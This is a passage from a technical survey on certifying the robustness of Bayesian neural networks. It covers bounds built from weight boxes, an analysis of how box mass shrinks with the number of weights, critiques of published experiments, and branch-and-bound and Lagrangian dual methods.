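The bound is sound for any number of boxes. For example, a weight vector that lies in three boxes with limits of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 contributes 2.1 to the first sum, and the three pairs subtract 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which leaves 0.2. This is less than the 0.8 it could safely contribute, so the bound is looser but still sound. The loss can be severe when many boxes overlap heavily. With four identical boxes, Bonferroni's first lower bound on the mass of the union is negative. The exact formula needs 2ᴹ − 1 terms for M boxes, which is 31 for five boxes but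 more than a million for 20.

### Regression and the weights outside the boxes

The bound for classification relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, but in regression the output can usually be any number. Wicker and colleagues state that the bound for regression follows in the same way, with the network's output in place of the softmax. The remaining mass r must then be multiplied by the lowest possible output, which is minus infinity. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to the weights outside any finite set of bounded boxes, so r is never zero and the lower bound is always minus infinity. The upper bound is plus infinity for the same reason, so both bounds are valid but uninformative.

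If the small network's logit is treated as a regression output, its posterior average is at least 1.8 throughout T. For weights in the ±2σ box, the output lies between 1.152 and 3.168. The other 8.9% of the posterior includes networks with arbitrarily large negative outputs, because w2 has no lower limit. These networks hardly affect the average, since the most extreme ones are extremely improbable, but the bound does not reflect this.

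The result becomes useful if the system clips its outputs to a fixed range, or if the posterior allows only a bounded range for each weight. A bound on the average squared output would also be enough. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights outside the boxes can change the average by at most

√( r · E[f(x)²] ).

For the small network, E[f(x)²] is at most 4.94 on T, so this is at most 0.66. The lower bound on the average output is then 0.911 · 1.152 − 0.66 = 0.39, which is far below 1.8 but finite. For a deep network, a sound bound on E[f(x)²] would need its own proof.

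The problem disappears if the decision is the median instead of the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error. At every x in T, 91.1% of the networks have outputs between 1.152 and 3.168, so the median must also lie in that range, however extreme the other outputs are. Wicker and colleagues give a general version of this argument, which works whenever the boxes contain more than half of the posterior probability.

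### Mass and the number of weights

A box with a large mass in two dimensions can have almost none in many dimensions, because a network is in the box only if every one of its weights is within its interval. A single weight falls outside ±2.5σ only 1.2% of the time. Among 100,000 independent weights, about 1,200 do so in a typical draw, and one is enough to put the network outside the box. The following table gives the mass of a box centred on the posterior mean:

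| Number of weights | ±2.5σ | ±3σ | ±5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.287 | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.067 | 0.999 |
| 101,770 | about 10⁻⁵⁵² | about 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.943 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁵⁴²⁷ | about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ | 0.564 |

The fourth row corresponds to a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) make the same point in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using 1,000 weights and ±3σ. They add that using more boxes of the same size cannot solve the problem, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues are more optimistic in their preprint, where they say that, for a given error, the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. The mass formula supports Batten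 and colleagues. Covering half of the digit classifier's posterior with boxes of ±2.5σ would take more than 10⁵⁵¹ boxes, even if each had as much mass as the central one.

Boxes around sampled weight vectors do even worse. A sampled weight is usually some distance from its mean, so its interval covers more of one tail and less of the centre. For 101,770 weights, a typical sampled box of ±2.5σ has a mass of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Two such boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for every weight. The probability of this is 0.9996 for a single weight but about 10⁻¹⁸ for all 101,770, so Bonferroni's correction is irrelevant at this size.

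Widening the box is much more effective than adding boxes. To hold 90% of the posterior, a central box needs a half-width of about 3.9σ for 1,000 weights, 4.9σ for 101,770 and 5.7σ for ten million. The width grows slowly because Gaussian tails fall off very fast, so one box can feasibly cover 90% of the posterior even for large networks.

It is then difficult to prove anything about the networks in such a box. The limits on a neuron's value grow in proportion to the standard deviation σ of the weights. For the earlier neuron with 784 inputs, a ±5σ box gave limits of ±98 with σ = 0.05. The limits would be about ±2 with σ = 0.001, and about ±0.02 with σ = 0.00001, which is small enough for a useful bound. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of around 0.00001 in the fully connected digit classifiers that Wicker and colleagues tested in 2020. All the networks in such a posterior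 are nearly identical, so their average prediction is close to that of a single network with the mean weights. *BNN-DP* likewise describes dividing the weight space as suitable only for small networks or small variances.

Dividing the large box helps little. When σ = 0.05, halving one weight's interval reduces the neuron's range of 196 by only 0.125. Halving all 784 intervals would help much more, but it would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for that one neuron.

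### The 2023 experiment on handwritten digits

The numbers in the preprint's main test of decision robustness are hard to reconcile with this formula. Wicker and colleagues trained the digit classifier with 101,770 weights on MNIST, using variational inference with independent Gaussian weights. They modified the likelihood to encourage robustness, following *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021). They computed bounds on the averaged probability of the true class for 1,000 test images. They report using IBP and five sampled weight boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. One image took about 25 seconds on a single processor core.

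The preprint reports that the lower bound, averaged over the images, was still above one half at ε = 0.075, so by this measure the BNN was "still robust on average". We can't tell from this average how many of the images have a certificate, because very high bounds on some can offset low bounds on others. At ε = 0.25, the average bounds were still strictly between 0 and 1.

With the settings as printed, the formula cannot give an average lower bound above one half. A central box of ±2.5σ has a mass of about 10⁻⁵⁵², and no box of that size can have more. The lower bound from five boxes is therefore at most 5 · 10⁻⁵⁵² for every image, even at ε = 0 and even if all the networks in the boxes classify the image perfectly. The upper bound is 1 to more than 500 decimal places.

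A narrow posterior cannot explain the difference, because the mass of a box depends only on its width in standard deviations. A network with only its last layer Bayesian would not explain it either, because that layer has 1,290 weights and biases, and a central box of ±2.5σ over them has a mass of about 10⁻⁷.

Wicker and colleagues do not explain the earlier figures in the main text of the 2024 conference version. They state the same bound and mass formula there, but their MNIST experiment concerns P_safe instead of the averaged decision.

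Batten and colleagues found an error in the public code for the 2020 paper, which used the same kind of boxes to bound P_safe. The code combined the intervals in the wrong order. For each weight, it computed the probability of falling in any of the boxes' intervals, then multiplied these probabilities over all the weights. Suppose there are two weights and two boxes, one with both weights in [0, 1] and the other with both in [2, 3]. The code would also count the networks with one weight in [0, 1] and the other in [2, 3], which are in neither box. Batten and colleagues say this led to large overestimates. They asked two other experts to check the code without telling them what to look for, and both found the same error.

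This finding concerns the 2020 code, and Batten and colleagues do not say whether it affected the 2023 results. It would not be enough to explain those results, because with five sampled boxes of ±2.5σ and 101,770 weights, the faulty calculation would still give a mass below 10⁻⁸⁰.

The reported figures therefore do not follow from the formula and settings as printed, and the later publications do not resolve the discrepancy. The same doubt applies to the certificates of uncertainty for clothing images described earlier, which used the same network and settings, and to the traffic-sign results, where three boxes of ±3σ had to cover 471,000 weights. In the preprint, the results of all 100 runs of a PGD attack on an MNIST image fell between the two bounds. This is necessary for sound bounds, but it does not show that the boxes had enough mass.

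None of this affects the proof of the bound, and the BNN may well be as robust as reported. A box of ±5σ would cover 94% of its posterior, so a certificate is possible in principle if the posterior is narrow enough for IBP to give useful limits over that box.

### Posteriors with finitely many networks

The problem of mass disappears when the posterior is a short list of weight vectors, as with HMC or an ensemble. Each box can then shrink to a single point. If there are N equally likely networks, each point has a mass of 1/N, and together they cover the whole posterior. Different points never overlap, so Bonferroni's correction is unnecessary too. Since the weights in each box are fixed, any verifier for ordinary networks can supply the limits. The lower bound becomes

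(1/N) Σᵢ min over x in T of p(c|x,wᵢ),

or a sound lower bound on it. Regression also works, because no mass remains for the worst conceivable output to multiply.

To cover the posterior, the method has to process nearly every network on the list. With 500 samples, each has a mass of 0.002, so a certificate needs at least 251 of them. Wicker and colleagues observed this in their aircraft tests, where HMC required many more samples than a Gaussian posterior with suitably wide boxes. For dropout, this is usually infeasible. If 100 units are each switched off with probability one half, there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely patterns, and a certificate would have to cover more than half of them.

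Verifying the networks one at a time still lets the adversary choose a different input for each. The average of a finite list of N networks is one large network, in which the N members receive the same input, run in parallel with no connections between them, and feed a last layer that averages their probabilities. Verifying this large network restricts the adversary to a single input.

Linear bounds show where the gain comes from. Take two equally likely networks and an input x in [−1, 1], and suppose LBP has proved that

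p(c|x,w₁) ≥ 0.6 + 0.3x and p(c|x,w₂) ≥ 0.6 − 0.3x.

Each right-hand side has a minimum of 0.3, so verifying the networks separately gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the average. Averaging the two linear functions before minimizing takes no longer and gives 0.6 for every x, which proves the decision for c. Averaging first does not improve the IBP bound, because IBP discards the dependence on x and returns 0.3 for each network even if they are verified together.

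*BNN-DP* mentions this approach for HMC and dropout, where its method for Gaussian posteriors would compute piecewise linear bounds on a weighted sum of fixed networks. An average of the regression outputs of ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, so complete verifiers can in principle find its exact minimum. For classification, the verifier also has to relax each member network's softmax.

Computing linear bounds for the combined network takes about N times as long as for one member, since no hidden neuron depends on another member's weights. A complete search can be much slower. Ten networks with 30 unstable neurons each have up to 10 × 2³⁰ on/off combinations (about ten billion) if they are verified separately, but up to 2³⁰⁰ if they are verified jointly. An intermediate option is to split the networks into groups, verify each group jointly and average the results. This is sound for any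 grouping, and the adversary can then choose a different input for each group instead of for each network.

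## Bounding the share of the posterior that is robust

Boxes of weights can also bound P_safe, the posterior probability of drawing a network that is robust on all of T. This is easier in some respects than bounding the average. A verifier can ignore the softmax, as it can for any single network. Extreme outputs in regression also cause no special difficulty, because each network counts only as safe or unsafe.

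### Safe and unsafe weights

Let H be the set of safe weights, those whose networks meet the requirement everywhere in T:

H = { w : fʷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T }.

All other weights form the unsafe set K. Every draw from the posterior lands in one of the two, so

P_safe = P(H) = 1 − P(K).

For a real network, neither set has a usable description. But suppose a method has found boxes H₁, H₂, … inside H and boxes K₁, K₂, … inside K, none of which overlap. Then

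Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) ≤ P_safe ≤ 1 − Σⱼ P(Kⱼ).

The gap between the bounds is the posterior mass that the method has not yet classified. A box in which 99% of the networks are safe adds nothing to either sum until the method splits it into smaller boxes. Every box contributes to a bound on the average, however.

The small network f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x) is safe if it gives class 1 a probability of at least 0.80 for every x in T = [0.9, 1.1]. This requires a logit of at least ln 4 = 1.386. With positive weights, the logit is lowest at x = 0.9, so the network is safe exactly when w1·w2 ≥ 1.540. The safe set lies above a hyperbola and has a posterior mass of about 0.954. The box with w1 ≥ 0.878 and w2 ≥ 1.755 contains only safe networks and has a mass of 0.791. The box with w1 ≤ 0.877 and w2 ≤ 1.755 contains only unsafe networks and has a mass of 0.012. P_safe is therefore between 0.791 and 0.988, and adding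 smaller boxes along the hyperbola would narrow this range as far as one likes.

### Searching for safe boxes

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues searched for safe boxes by sampling. Their algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and places a box around it, whose width in each dimension is a fixed multiple of that weight's spread. It propagates T and the box through the network with IBP or LBP, and keeps the box only if the output bounds satisfy every inequality that defines S. After a set number of draws, it merges overlapping boxes and adds up their masses.

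A larger multiple gives boxes with more mass, but they are more likely to fail the check. A box may fail because it contains a single bad network or because the bounds are too loose, so a failure does not mean the box is unsafe.

The method is sound, but the public code combined the boxes weight by weight, which is the error that Batten and colleagues found. This presumably inflated the 97.0% and 98.7% quoted earlier for the aircraft advisories, which used 9,000 sampled boxes. With that many boxes, the intervals for any one weight can together cover almost its whole distribution. The product of these per-weight probabilities is then close to 1, even if the boxes hold almost no posterior mass.

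### Proving that a whole box fails

The 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound. A safe network has to be right on all of T, but one bad input is enough to make a network unsafe. The algorithm therefore looks for a single input on which every network in a box fails:

1. Draw a weight vector w and place a box around it.
2. Attack the network with weights w, for example with PGD, to find an input x′ in T on which it fails.
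3. Propagate the box of weights through the network with the input fixed at x′.
4. If every output within the resulting bounds lies outside S, count the whole box as unsafe.

The attack needs no guarantee, because the proof comes from the propagation in step 3. A poor choice of x′ can only make the check fail. Fixing the input also tightens the bounds, since only the weights vary. In the small network, an attack would choose x′ = 0.9, where every network in the box with w1 ≤ 0.877 and w2 ≤ 1.755 fails. If all the networks in a box fail but no single input makes them all fail, the method must split the box to classify it.

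### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

The largest application of these bounds is a system that advises an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 BNNs for different kinds of encounter, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons. They divided the whole input space into 1.8 million boxes and computed both bounds on P_safe for each box. This is much more ambitious than most robustness studies, which test small balls around selected inputs.

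Wicker and colleagues called a region safe if the lower bound exceeded 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05. They reported 74.0% of regions as safe, 20.6% as unsafe and 5.9% as undecided. (These add up to 100.5% because the counts in the table exceed its stated total.) Strong left and strong right had the lowest safe shares, 53.4% and 55.0%, which they attribute to a shortage of training examples. They also infer from the system's 92% accuracy that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust, although the 18% includes undecided regions.

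The calculation used LBP and five sampled boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. Computing both bounds took an average of 0.544 seconds per region, or about eleven days in total if run in sequence. The parallel run took 61 hours.

The mass formula rules out these results at the stated settings. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases. Even a box centred on the posterior mean has a mass of only

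0.9876¹²⁵⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷,

so five boxes cover less than a millionth of the posterior. The lower bound on P_safe cannot exceed that figure, and the upper bound cannot fall below 0.999999. Every region should have come out as undecided. The preprint's introduction gives the networks about 5,000 parameters, which would make the boxes' mass smaller still. The coding error from 2020 would not explain the table either, since with five boxes it would give a value of roughly 0.1, far below 0.98. The networks may really be as robust as the table indicates, but boxes of this size cannot prove it.

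The same problem affects the preprint's use of the bounds to find how large a perturbation a BNN tolerates. Wicker and colleagues increase ε until the lower bound on P_safe no longer exceeds 0.7, and separately decrease it until the upper bound is no longer below 0.7. For a BNN that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements, they report that it is typically robust at ε ≈ 0.03 and typically not at ε ≈ 0.06. This network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and so 1,001 weights and biases. They used ten boxes of ±2σ, which together can hold at most 6 × 10⁻²⁰ of the posterior.

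### Expanding the boxes

Batten and colleagues let each box grow instead of fixing its size in advance. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), draws a weight vector w and tests the box w ± λσ for a small λ. If LBP proves it safe, PIE tests w ± 2λσ, then w ± 3λσ, and so on until a test fails. PIE keeps the last box that passed.

Their second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), lets a box extend further in some directions than in others. It computes the derivative of the safety margin, for example the required class's logit minus a rival's, with respect to each weight. The weight's interval then extends 1 + ρ times as far in the direction that raises the margin as in the opposite direction. If the derivative is zero, as it is for weights that feed an inactive ReLU, both sides get the extra length. The derivatives describe the network only near w and may be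 inaccurate further away, but the proof remains sound because LBP still checks every box.

In the small network, increasing either weight raises the logit, so a safe box needs only lower limits. A symmetric box around the posterior mean stays safe up to ±1.22σ and has a mass of 0.607. Keeping the same lower limits but removing the upper ones raises the mass to 0.791.

Batten and colleagues state that both algorithms give a lower bound at least as high as that from fixed boxes around the same samples. This follows directly for PIE, because it tests the fixed box first and only enlarges it from there. They say that the proof for GIE is similar. But in the algorithm as printed, GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one, so it can fail the test when the fixed box passes. The guarantee would hold for GIE if it also tested the fixed box first.

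For the experiments, they corrected the 2020 code, used grid search to tune the size of the fixed boxes, and allowed every method the same number of LBP calls per image. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe, where "2×50" means two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

| Data and network | ε | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 0.025 | 96% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
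| MNIST, 1×256 | 0.025 | 94% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, 1×512 | 0.025 | 94% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 0.001 | 92% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2×512 | 0.001 | 82% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2×50 | 0.01 | 96% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2×150 | 0.001 | 92% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

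The abstract describes the bounds as up to 40% tighter, which does not match the table. The largest gain is 32.4 percentage points, on the first network, and the bound for 1×512 almost quadruples. Most of the improvement comes from the expansion itself. The gradients usually add a few points, but they can add much more for individual images. On one CIFAR-10 image, setting ρ to 0.2 instead of 0 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

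CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. Its row in the table uses ε = 0, so the input region contains only the original image, and the row bounds the share of networks that classify that image correctly, not the share that resist adversarial examples. Only the last three layers of this network are Bayesian. The first six MNIST networks are those from 2020, which have very narrow posteriors. Batten and colleagues trained 2×50 and 2×150 to have posteriors about a hundred times as wide, and these two networks are the more demanding tests of the method.

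Nearly identical networks tend to be all safe or all unsafe. For 1×256, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. The mass formula also contributes to this pattern. If the centre of a box is itself a random draw, the distance between it and another draw has √2 times the standard deviation of a single weight. The expected mass of a box of half-width kσ is therefore

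erf(k/2)ⁿ,

which is the mass of a box around the posterior mean that is narrower by a factor of √2. For the 101,770 weights of 1×128, the expected mass rises from below 1% at ±5.7σ to about 95% at ±7.1σ. A box thus counts for almost nothing until it is very wide, and then a little more width captures nearly the whole posterior. In the experiments PIE took about eight steps to reach a meaningful bound and at most 13 to reach its maximum.

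Starting from the posterior mean would be more efficient for a Gaussian posterior, because a narrower box would then contain the same mass. Adding more boxes hardly helps at this size, so the result depends on how large a single box LBP can verify. For most of the networks in the table, the bounds were below the estimates from sampled networks.

### Branch and bound for random inputs

Fixed or growing boxes leave some mass unclassified, and branch and bound can reduce it systematically. Researchers developed the probabilistic version for a different problem, in which the weights are fixed and the input is random. A typical question is how likely a controller is to give a safe command when its sensor readings contain Gaussian noise.

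*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input is safe. The algorithm starts with a box containing all possible inputs and bounds the network's output over it. If these output bounds show that every input in the box is safe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound, and if they show that every input is unsafe, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part. The method is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. On a collision-avoidance benchmark it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

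The choice of splits makes a large difference. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fits a regression tree to them, whose leaves are boxes. It then checks each box with CROWN and refines the undecided box with the highest probability first. On nine collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after at most 386 seconds, while a basic version that halves the longest side timed out after two hours on all nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share was between 8% and 65%, although the method also stopped at a coarser threshold there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number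 of inputs.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on whether a neuron is on or off instead of splitting the inputs. In each part, linear bound propagation turns the safety condition and the conditions on the neurons into linear inequalities in the input. The probability that they all hold bounds the part's contribution. They tested whether each method could decide within two minutes if the probability of a safe output was at least 0.95. On MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob decided every case and the method of Boetius and colleagues decided 23%. On collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, BaB-prob decided 48% and the method of Boetius and colleagues 92%. The soundness proof assumes exact probabilities for the linear inequalities, but the experiments estimated them by sampling, so the results hold only with high confidence, usually above 99.99%.

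### Splitting over weights

In principle, the same search would work for a BNN, with boxes of weights in place of boxes of inputs. The main obstacle, as Boetius and colleagues point out, is that networks usually have far more weights than inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for every weight in one of the 1,255-weight aircraft networks gives 2¹²⁵⁵. A search need not split every weight, but it gains little from splitting only a few.

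Splitting only the weights would also not make the search complete. Even if a box shrinks to a single weight vector, the verifier still has to prove that this network is safe on all of T, and its bounds may be too loose for that. A complete search would have to split T or the neurons as well.

Splitting on neurons is also harder when the weights are random. With fixed weights, each input puts a neuron in one state, so the two cases divide the input space, but a single random weight vector can turn a neuron on for one input in T and off for another, and then it belongs to neither case. Fixing x, as the upper bound does, removes this difficulty. But a deeper network's output is still a polynomial in the weights, so its safety condition is not a linear inequality.

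One part of the method of Wang and Tsiotras does carry over. For a large box R, LBP gives a lower bound on the output that is linear in x and w. Minimising it over x leaves a function v·w + e, so every weight vector in R with v·w + e ≥ t is safe, where t is the required output. For a Gaussian posterior, v·w is a single Gaussian variable, and

P_safe ≥ Prob( v·w + e ≥ t ) − Prob( w is outside R ).

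For the small network, with R extending three standard deviations from the mean, this gives 0.916. The true value is 0.954, and the best single box found above gave 0.791. The method effectively replaces a box with a half-space, whose mass does not shrink as weights are added. But R still has to contain most of the posterior, and the linear bound must hold for every network in R, including the extreme ones at its corners.

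Sampling avoids the dependence on dimension. Cardelli and colleagues need 292 networks for their statistical estimate whether each network has two weights or two million, though larger networks take longer to verify. If the posterior is a finite list of networks, as with HMC, a complete verifier can check them all and obtain P_safe exactly.

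## Bounding the expectation by Lagrangian duality

The box methods take the worst network in each box, as if an adversary chose the weights as well as the input. Lagrangian duality allows a verifier to average over each layer's weights inside the bound. The approach grew out of earlier work on networks with fixed weights and a random input.

### A random input and fixed weights

In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) considered a network f(x, z). An adversary chooses x from a box, and the system draws the latent vector z from a standard Gaussian. For every x in the box, c·f(x, z) + d must be negative with high probability.

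Suppose first that z lies in a box [α, β]. Bound propagation then gives limits for every neuron, and a dual bound like the one for fixed weights gives, for any multipliers λ,

c·f(x, z) + d ≤ g(λ) + ν·z for every allowed x.

The vector ν depends on λ but not on z, so the right-hand side is a single Gaussian variable with mean g(λ) and standard deviation ‖ν‖. Therefore

Prob( c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ½ erfc( −g(λ) / (√2 ‖ν‖) ) + Prob( z is outside [α, β] ),

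where erfc is 1 − erf. The last term accounts for latent vectors outside the box, where the dual bound may fail. Gradient descent can choose λ and the box together, since the whole expression is differentiable. The linear bound holds for all x at once, so the same figure also limits the probability of drawing a z for which any x at all violates the requirement.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested this on a neural process, a model that predicts a distribution over functions from a few known points. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. The part they verified had three hidden layers of 64 units. For input intervals of width 0.02, they computed limits that the output stays within with probability at least 0.99, and these limits rose with the input, as expected. The demonstration was small and had no baseline. Its randomness was also only a term added in the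 first layer, whereas the random weights of a BNN multiply the activations in every layer.

### Multipliers that are functions

Lagrangian duality turns a constraint into a penalty. Suppose the task is to maximise c(y) subject to y = h(x), with x and y each in a given set. For any multiplier λ,

max c(y) ≤ max over x of λ·h(x) + max over y of ( c(y) − λ·y ).

The right-hand side adds the penalty λ·(h(x) − y) and drops the constraint. The penalty is zero whenever y = h(x), so the true maximum is still among the candidates, and the extra candidates can only raise the result. Every λ therefore gives a sound upper bound, and minimizing over λ gives the tightest one. Dropping the constraint also splits the problem into two parts that a solver can handle separately.

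In a BNN, the activations Hₖ after layer k are random even if the input is fixed. What passes from one layer to the next is a distribution pₖ, and the constraint between layers is

pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y|h) pₖ(h) dh for every y,

where πₖ(y|h) is the probability density of obtaining y from h when the weights of the next layer are drawn at random. This is one equation for each possible y. Each needs its own multiplier, so together the multipliers form a function λₖ₊₁(y). Berrada and colleagues call the result the functional Lagrangian.

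They maximise the violation of a requirement. For a required class A and a rival B, let c(y) be the softmax probability of B minus that of A when the logits are y. The primal problem is

OPT = max over x in T of E[ c(H_K) ], subject to the equations above,

and A beats B throughout T if OPT is negative. The dual is

g(λ) = max over x in T of E[ λ₁(H₁) | x ]
+ Σₖ max over h in Xₖ of ( E[ λₖ₊₁(Hₖ₊₁) | Hₖ = h ] − λₖ(h) )
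+ max over y in X_K of ( c(y) − λ_K(y) ),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1 and Xₖ is a box that contains every possible value of Hₖ.

The proof that g(λ) is never below OPT takes a few lines. For any input x, adding and subtracting the multipliers gives

E[ c(H_K) ] = E[ λ₁(H₁) ] + Σₖ E[ λₖ₊₁(Hₖ₊₁) − λₖ(Hₖ) ] + E[ c(H_K) − λ_K(H_K) ].

In each term of the sum, we first average over the weights of the next layer with Hₖ held fixed. This gives a function of Hₖ, whose average is at most its maximum over Xₖ. The same holds for the last term, and the first term is at most its maximum over T. Adding the maxima gives g(λ). The argument needs the weights of different layers to be independent, because otherwise Hₖ would carry information about the next layer's weights.

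The bound is exact for one choice of multipliers. Let λ_K = c and, working backwards, let λₖ(h) be the expected value of λₖ₊₁(Hₖ₊₁) when Hₖ = h, which is the expected final violation if layer k outputs h. All the terms in the dual then vanish except the first, which equals OPT. Berrada and colleagues prove this for requirements on the expectation of a function of the output, including requirements on averaged class probabilities. But computing these multipliers is as hard as the original problem, so in practice a verifier restricts the multipliers to a simple family of functions and adjusts their parameters by gradient descent.

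### Linear and richer multipliers

The simplest family is λₖ(h) = θₖ·h. For a layer that computes W·ReLU(h) + b, the expectation is

E[ θ·(W ReLU(h) + b) ] = θ·( E[W] ReLU(h) + E[b] ),

so only the mean weights matter. Each maximum over a hidden layer then separates into one problem per neuron, which a verifier solves by comparing the values at the neuron's lower limit, at zero and at its upper limit. With fixed weights and a linear objective, this gives the dual of the triangle program. Berrada and colleagues also show that quadratic multipliers, combined with a semidefinite relaxation of each layer's problem, recover the dual of an existing semidefinite relaxation.

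The spread of the weights still affects the bound. Linear multipliers average over the weights within each layer, but they are tested over activation ranges that must hold for every network the posterior can produce, so the most extreme networks determine those ranges.

The small network f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x) shows how much this matters. If we cut both Gaussians at three standard deviations, the logit lies in [0.882, 3.718]. The cut is symmetric, so the mean weights are still 1 and 2. To bound the probability of class 1 from below, every maximum becomes a minimum. Choosing θ₁ = 2θ₂ removes the middle term and leaves

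E[ sigmoid(f) ] ≥ 1.8 θ₂ + min over y in [0.882, 3.718] of ( sigmoid(y) − θ₂ y ).

The sigmoid is concave on this interval, so it lies above the chord between its endpoints. The best θ₂ is the slope of that chord, about 0.095, and the bound is the chord's height at 1.8, the lowest mean logit in T. With quadratic multipliers, a parabola below the sigmoid can replace the chord, and its average also depends on the variance of the logit.

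| Method | Lower bound on the averaged probability |
|---|---|
| Worst network in the box | 0.707 |
| Linear multipliers | 0.794 |
| Quadratic multipliers | 0.855 |
| True minimum | 0.855 |

Berrada and colleagues illustrate linear multipliers with a similar calculation, but their answer is wrong. Their problem reduces to bounding E[exp(−X)] from above, where X is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, truncated to the interval [0, 1]. They take the mean of X to be 1 and obtain a bound of about 0.37. The truncation is asymmetric, so the mean of X is 0.54, which gives a bound of 0.66. The true expectation is 0.61. The mistake does not affect the theorem or their BNNs, where the truncation is symmetric.

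Their only experiment with richer multipliers uses random inputs and a convolutional network with fixed weights. The network classifies MNIST digits and should have low confidence on other images, even after random noise changes them. The distribution of the noise is unknown, but it stays within ±0.04 per pixel and satisfies

E[ exp(tω) ] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, with σ = 0.1.

The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation alone and 5.6% with linear multipliers. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier raised it to 23.2%. Bound propagation took 228 seconds, and the richer multipliers added another 761 seconds. Any noise within ±0.04 that has mean zero satisfies the condition with σ = 0.04, so the experiment could have used this smaller value, which might have given a better bound.

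### The softmax term

The last part of the dual asks for the maximum of

μ·softmax(y) − θ·y

over a box of logits, where μ is 1 for class B, −1 for class A and 0 for the rest. This function is not concave, so an ordinary search for its maximum can end at the wrong peak. With two classes, for example, the problem may be to maximise sigmoid(y) − 0.1y over [−10, 10]. Starting from y = 2, gradient ascent finds a peak of 0.68 at y = 2.06, but the true maximum is 1.00, at y = −10. Using 0.68 would make the upper bound on the violation too low, and the verifier could certify a network that has an adversarial example.

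Berrada and colleagues avoid this by examining every possible kind of maximum. Each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases for ten classes. In each case, the derivatives with respect to the free logits must be zero:

pᵢ (μᵢ − κ) = θᵢ, where κ = μ·p

and p is the vector of softmax probabilities. Solving for pᵢ leaves κ as the only unknown, and κ is a root of a polynomial. The algorithm checks all the roots that lead to permitted logits and keeps the highest value. The polynomial as printed contains an error: a factor μᵢ(1 − r) should be μᵢ − r, where r is the softmax-weighted average of μ over the fixed logits. An implementation with the wrong factor could miss the maximum.

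The exact search is needed only once. While adjusting the multipliers, Berrada and colleagues use gradient ascent from a few starting points, since missing the maximum at this stage only gives a poor search direction. They then fix the multipliers and compute the final bound by enumeration. With enough parallel processors, this takes milliseconds for ten classes, however large the network, but 100 classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ cases, too many to enumerate.

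A looser but convex bound on the softmax could replace the enumeration. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives such bounds and tests them on ensembles of five networks, where they give tighter results than existing linear bounds.

### Experiments on stochastic networks

Berrada and colleagues used linear multipliers for all their stochastic networks. They first tested how well the networks detect foreign images, measured by the guaranteed AUC. The foreign images came from EMNIST for networks trained on MNIST, and from the related collection CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first network in the table is a BNN with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, whose Gaussian posterior they cut at three standard deviations. The others are convolutional networks with dropout in a single layer near the output.

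| Network | ε | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, 2×128 | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| BNN, 2×128 | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| BNN, 2×128 | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
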